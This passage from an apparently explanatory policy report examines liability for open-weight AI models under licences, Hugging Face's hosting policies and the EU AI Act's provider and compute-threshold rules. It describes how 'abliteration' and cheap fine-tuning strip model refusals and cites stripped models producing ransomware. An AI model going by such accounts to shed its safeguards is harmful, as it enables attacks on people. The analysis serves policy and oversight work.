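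Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* gives the developer more grounds to object to how its model is used, because the acceptable use policy is part of the contract. Meta can object even to a legal use if the policy forbids it. The limit of 700 million users keeps the largest technology companies from using Llama without Meta's agreement, but it doesn't address misuse by anyone smaller. The clause depends on user numbers at a single date, so as written it would not cover a company that reached 700 million users a year later.

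Neither developer can see what people do with a copy on their own machines. Meta might notice a forbidden use in a public product or an uploaded model, or hear about it from a customer or journalist. It would then have to find the person responsible and rely on copyright law, which may not cover weights. The risk of a lawsuit matters less to an anonymous uploader than to a pharmacy chain, and the uploader may also have removed the restrictions from the modified copy.

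After people misused VibeVoice, Microsoft could take down its own code but not the copies that others had already downloaded. If a licence forbids some use, a buyer should ask how the developer looks for breaches and request examples of times it acted on them.

### What Hugging Face removes

The operator of a site that hosts models for download has more information than the developer. It can see each file, its description and the account that uploaded it, and can delete the file without going to court. But it cannot see how people use a model after downloading it.

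Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models in July with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". These tags mean that somebody has removed the model's safeguards. Abliteration does this by altering the part of a model's weights that produces refusals. At the time of the public-radio report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. The method had recently become much easier to use.

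Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. An abliterated model will usually help with all three, but because it also helps with everything else, its maker can say it wasn't designed for them. In early October the site took down a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 that an uploader called Audnai had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another uploader's version, described on its page as "built for offensive cybersecurity", was still up in November. Its creators claimed that in tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left others up.

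Even a consistent rule against such labels would be easy to avoid, because uploaders could advertise the same weights differently. Audnai still offers another abliterated GLM-5.3 without "offensive cyber" in its name. Downloaders have to accept some conditions first, and Audnai says the model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

The site could test the models instead. Putting 850 harmful requests to each of 6,500 models would produce about 5.5 million answers, which software could grade. But a low refusal rate doesn't prove bad intent. A base model without safety training may also answer harmful requests, and some people have good reasons to want a model that never refuses. Evaluators have to remove a model's refusals to measure what it can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A university without OpenAI's resources could run a similar test on a model whose refusals somebody else has already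 removed. Companies that attack their own networks to find weaknesses also need software that will write attack code.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research with colleagues provided the scientific basis for abliteration, said he felt "a bit torn".

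Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from distributing models without safeguards to everyone. The distinction matters more as open models improve. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed.

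The research argument justifies access to stripped models, but not anonymous access for everyone. Hugging Face could require identity verification to download stripped versions of the most capable models, but not the thousands of small ones. Tse and colleagues describe identity checks and usage monitoring, by such sites and by the companies that deploy the models, as the main controls left once the weights are public. Sites can also use technical methods to identify a file's base model, or look for a watermark the developer put in the weights, but someone who tries can defeat both. Identity checks would also exclude people who can't safely give their names, and some uploaders would move to a site with fewer rules.

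The problem extends beyond hacking to sexual deepfakes. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a study by AI Forensics, a European non-profit, which found that Hugging Face hosts tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. Users can compare and improve these tools on the site. A victim who finds such an image usually can't tell which model produced it, so she can't report that model to the site.

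Hugging Face's decisions have drawn more attention since Nvidia bought the company. Nvidia makes chips that run open models, and it signed the July letter asking the US government not to restrict those models. It now has a commercial interest in the models on the site and responsibility for the site's rules.

### Who counts as a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is usually the company that develops it and offers it in the EU under its own name. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 computing operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document the model.

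Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add models trained with fewer operations that are as capable or influential. A developer cannot escape the category by pointing to a model's safeguards, according to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines. This is sensible for models with open weights, since others may remove the safeguards.

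The guidelines also explain who counts as the provider when several parties are involved. In this table, the pharmacy chain again stands for a company that uses somebody else's model.

| Situation | Provider of the model |
|---|---|
| A developer uploads its model to a download site | The developer, not the site |
| A company has another firm develop a model and offers it under its own name | The company that offers it |
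| The chain builds an unmodified model into a product | The developer, while the chain may have separate duties for the product |
| The chain makes a significant change to the model | The chain, for the changed version |
| The developer supplies the model only outside the EU and clearly rules out its use there, but the chain sells a product in the EU that contains it | The chain |

In the last case, the developer's terms move a legal duty to its customer. The chain should therefore check the terms for such an exclusion before building anything, because it might otherwise be held responsible for a model whose training it knows little about.

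When a model is fine-tuned through a hosted service, who counts as having modified it depends on the facts. The European Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor, which could make the company that runs the service responsible for a change even though its customer chose the training examples.

### The one-third rule

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the new training takes more than a third as many computing operations as the original training.

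Suppose a model took 3×10^24 operations to train. That is roughly what 2.1 million chip-hours, OpenAI's figure for the larger gpt-oss model, would amount to if each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. The threshold is then:

3×10^24 ÷ 3 = 10^24 operations

A typical fine-tuning run might take 10^20 operations, one ten-thousandth of the threshold. On the same chips, at $4 an hour, that run would cost about $280, compared with about $2.8 million to reach the threshold.

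Removing a model's refusals can take far less. A common estimate for training is six operations for each weight and each token. If the model has 70 billion weights, and someone trains it five times over on ten harmful examples of 500 tokens each, the total is:

6 × (7×10^10) × (10 × 500 × 5) ≈ 10^16 operations

This is a hundred-millionth of the threshold. Abliteration can do the same job with no training at all.

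If the developer hasn't published how much computing it used and the modifier can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of about 3.3×10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 for any other model. In this example, the fixed threshold would be 30 times lower than one based on the developer's actual figure, but still more than 300 times the size of a typical run.

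Successive changes can also fall outside the rule. If two companies in turn each add 20% of a model's original training, each seems to stay below a third, although the final model has had 40% more training than the original.

The Commission set the threshold this high partly so that small companies could adapt models without taking on a developer's paperwork. It also argues that a developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk, so the modifier should assess it. This implies that smaller changes remain the developer's concern. Before publishing a model with systemic risk, the developer should therefore consider what cheap fine-tuning can do to it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

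The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold and says that it may change its approach. Computing power is only an indicator of whether a change is significant, and Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, notes that the Commission wants this assessed case by case. In principle, the Commission could decide that a modification that used little computing power had greatly increased a model's systemic risk. But it says in its FAQ that most fine-tuning will not make companies providers, so anyone who relied on this would have a good argument against such a decision.

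### The gap this leaves

Suppose someone modifies the model in the example so that it no longer refuses requests, then uploads it to Hugging Face. The original model is below the threshold for systemic risk, so the Act did not require its developer to test for dangerous uses. The uploader used too little computing power to become a provider, and Hugging Face is not a provider either, so the rules for general-purpose models do not require anyone to make the modified model safe.

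A company that later builds the file into a product may have duties for that product, and someone who uses the file to commit a crime is still criminally liable. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, so other EU laws may also apply to the site. But these duties may take effect too late if an attacker downloads the file and runs it privately.

Lowering the compute threshold alone wouldn't fix this. A modifier who becomes the provider of a model without systemic risk has to document the change, have a copyright policy and summarise the new training data. None of these duties requires testing whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

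### Open-source models

The Act exempts developers of some open models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and giving information to companies that build on the models. If these developers are outside the EU, they also don't need a representative there. The exemption never applies to models with systemic risk, and exempt developers must still meet the duties on copyright and training data.

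To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use, and let people obtain, use, change and redistribute the model for free. The European Commission says that limits based on the number of users disqualify a licence, so a licence with a user limit like Meta's would fail. A ban on commercial use would also disqualify a licence. Apache 2.0, the licence for gpt-oss, grants all four permissions, so gpt-oss is much more likely to qualify.

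Developers can keep some safety measures and still get the exemption. The Commission accepts licence terms that forbid particular uses posing a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly target certain people. It also accepts reasonable checks on who is downloading the model. A developer could therefore require the identity checks suggested for Hugging Face, and its model would still count as open source.

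Because of the exemption, a company like the pharmacy chain will have to pay for more of its own testing if it builds on an open model. The supplier of a closed model must give the chain information about the model's abilities and limits. The developer of an exempt open model must publish information about these too, but need not prepare the full documentation. The chain can examine the open model's weights, which partly makes up for the reduced documentation.

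### Enforcement so far

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Models already on the EU market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough.

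The Commission can evaluate a model and ask its provider to reduce the model's risks or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A recall could take a closed model out of use, as the US government's order did with Fable 5, but it would not remove existing copies of an open one. The Commission can collect a fine only if it can identify the provider and the provider has the money to pay.

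The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company planning a modification near the threshold would be wise to record its computing use and what the new training changed.

In July 2026 the EU published Regulation 2026/1744, which amends the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models remain in place (DLA Piper, 2026), but the amendments change who supervises some products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has sole authority over a product when the same company or group developed both the product and the general-purpose model inside it. One supervisor can then examine the weights, filters and product together. If the pharmacy chain builds its assistant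 on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model, while a national authority will usually supervise the assistant. A wrong dose could come from the model or the assistant, so the two authorities would need to share what they find.

### Developers or those who control the use?

The best argument for putting more duties on developers is that some safeguards are possible only before a model is published. Only the developer can filter the pretraining data or decide to keep the weights private. Developers are also fewer and easier to find than the people who modify their models, who are often anonymous. If 500 pharmacy chains use the medical assistant, its developer could find the confusion between pounds and kilograms before any of them do. Otherwise, each chain might have to find it separately.

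A developer that publishes a capable model also has to expect somebody to remove its refusals, since Hugging Face hosts thousands of models altered this way. It is therefore fair to ask the developer to test the model without its refusals, even though someone else will remove them.

The opposing argument is that each party should be responsible for what it controls. After a model's release, a hospital using it can see its own patients, choose its search tools and stop an employee from misusing the model on its computers, but the developer can't. If developers had to pay for every harm done with their weights, few would publish them, and the benefits of open models would disappear along with the dangers. People who deliberately remove a safeguard would also have less reason to be careful if the developer had to pay for the results.

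That principle works well for a hospital or a pharmacy chain, but badly for an uploader who cannot be found, or who causes €10 million of damage and has €5,000. Making the uploader liable may still be just, but it does little for the victims and may not deter someone who expects to remain anonymous.

A workable division of duties would depend on how easily each party could have foreseen and prevented the harm. The developer would be responsible for what it put into the model and for easy changes it should have expected, such as the removal of refusals. It would have to test for those changes before release, but would not be liable for every crime that follows. A company that fine-tunes a model would be responsible for the effects of its own data and scoring rule, and a deployer for its tools, its users and the checks around the model. A download site would be responsible for enforcing its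 own rules consistently and acting on reports.

Lawmakers could also base a modifier's duties on what the modification did to the model, regardless of its cost. The law could require anyone who publishes a model after deliberately removing its safety training to disclose the removal, name the base model and tell the hosting site who really owns the account. Tse and colleagues report a related proposal from China's cybersecurity standards committee, which wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell people what risks and responsibilities come with a downloaded model.

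Honest researchers could follow a disclosure rule with little effort, and a site could check a suspicious upload by running it. Dishonest uploaders would lie or go elsewhere. With truthful labels, the site would know which downloads to restrict and whom to contact about them. The labels would give attackers little extra help in finding stripped models, because uploaders already advertise them openly.
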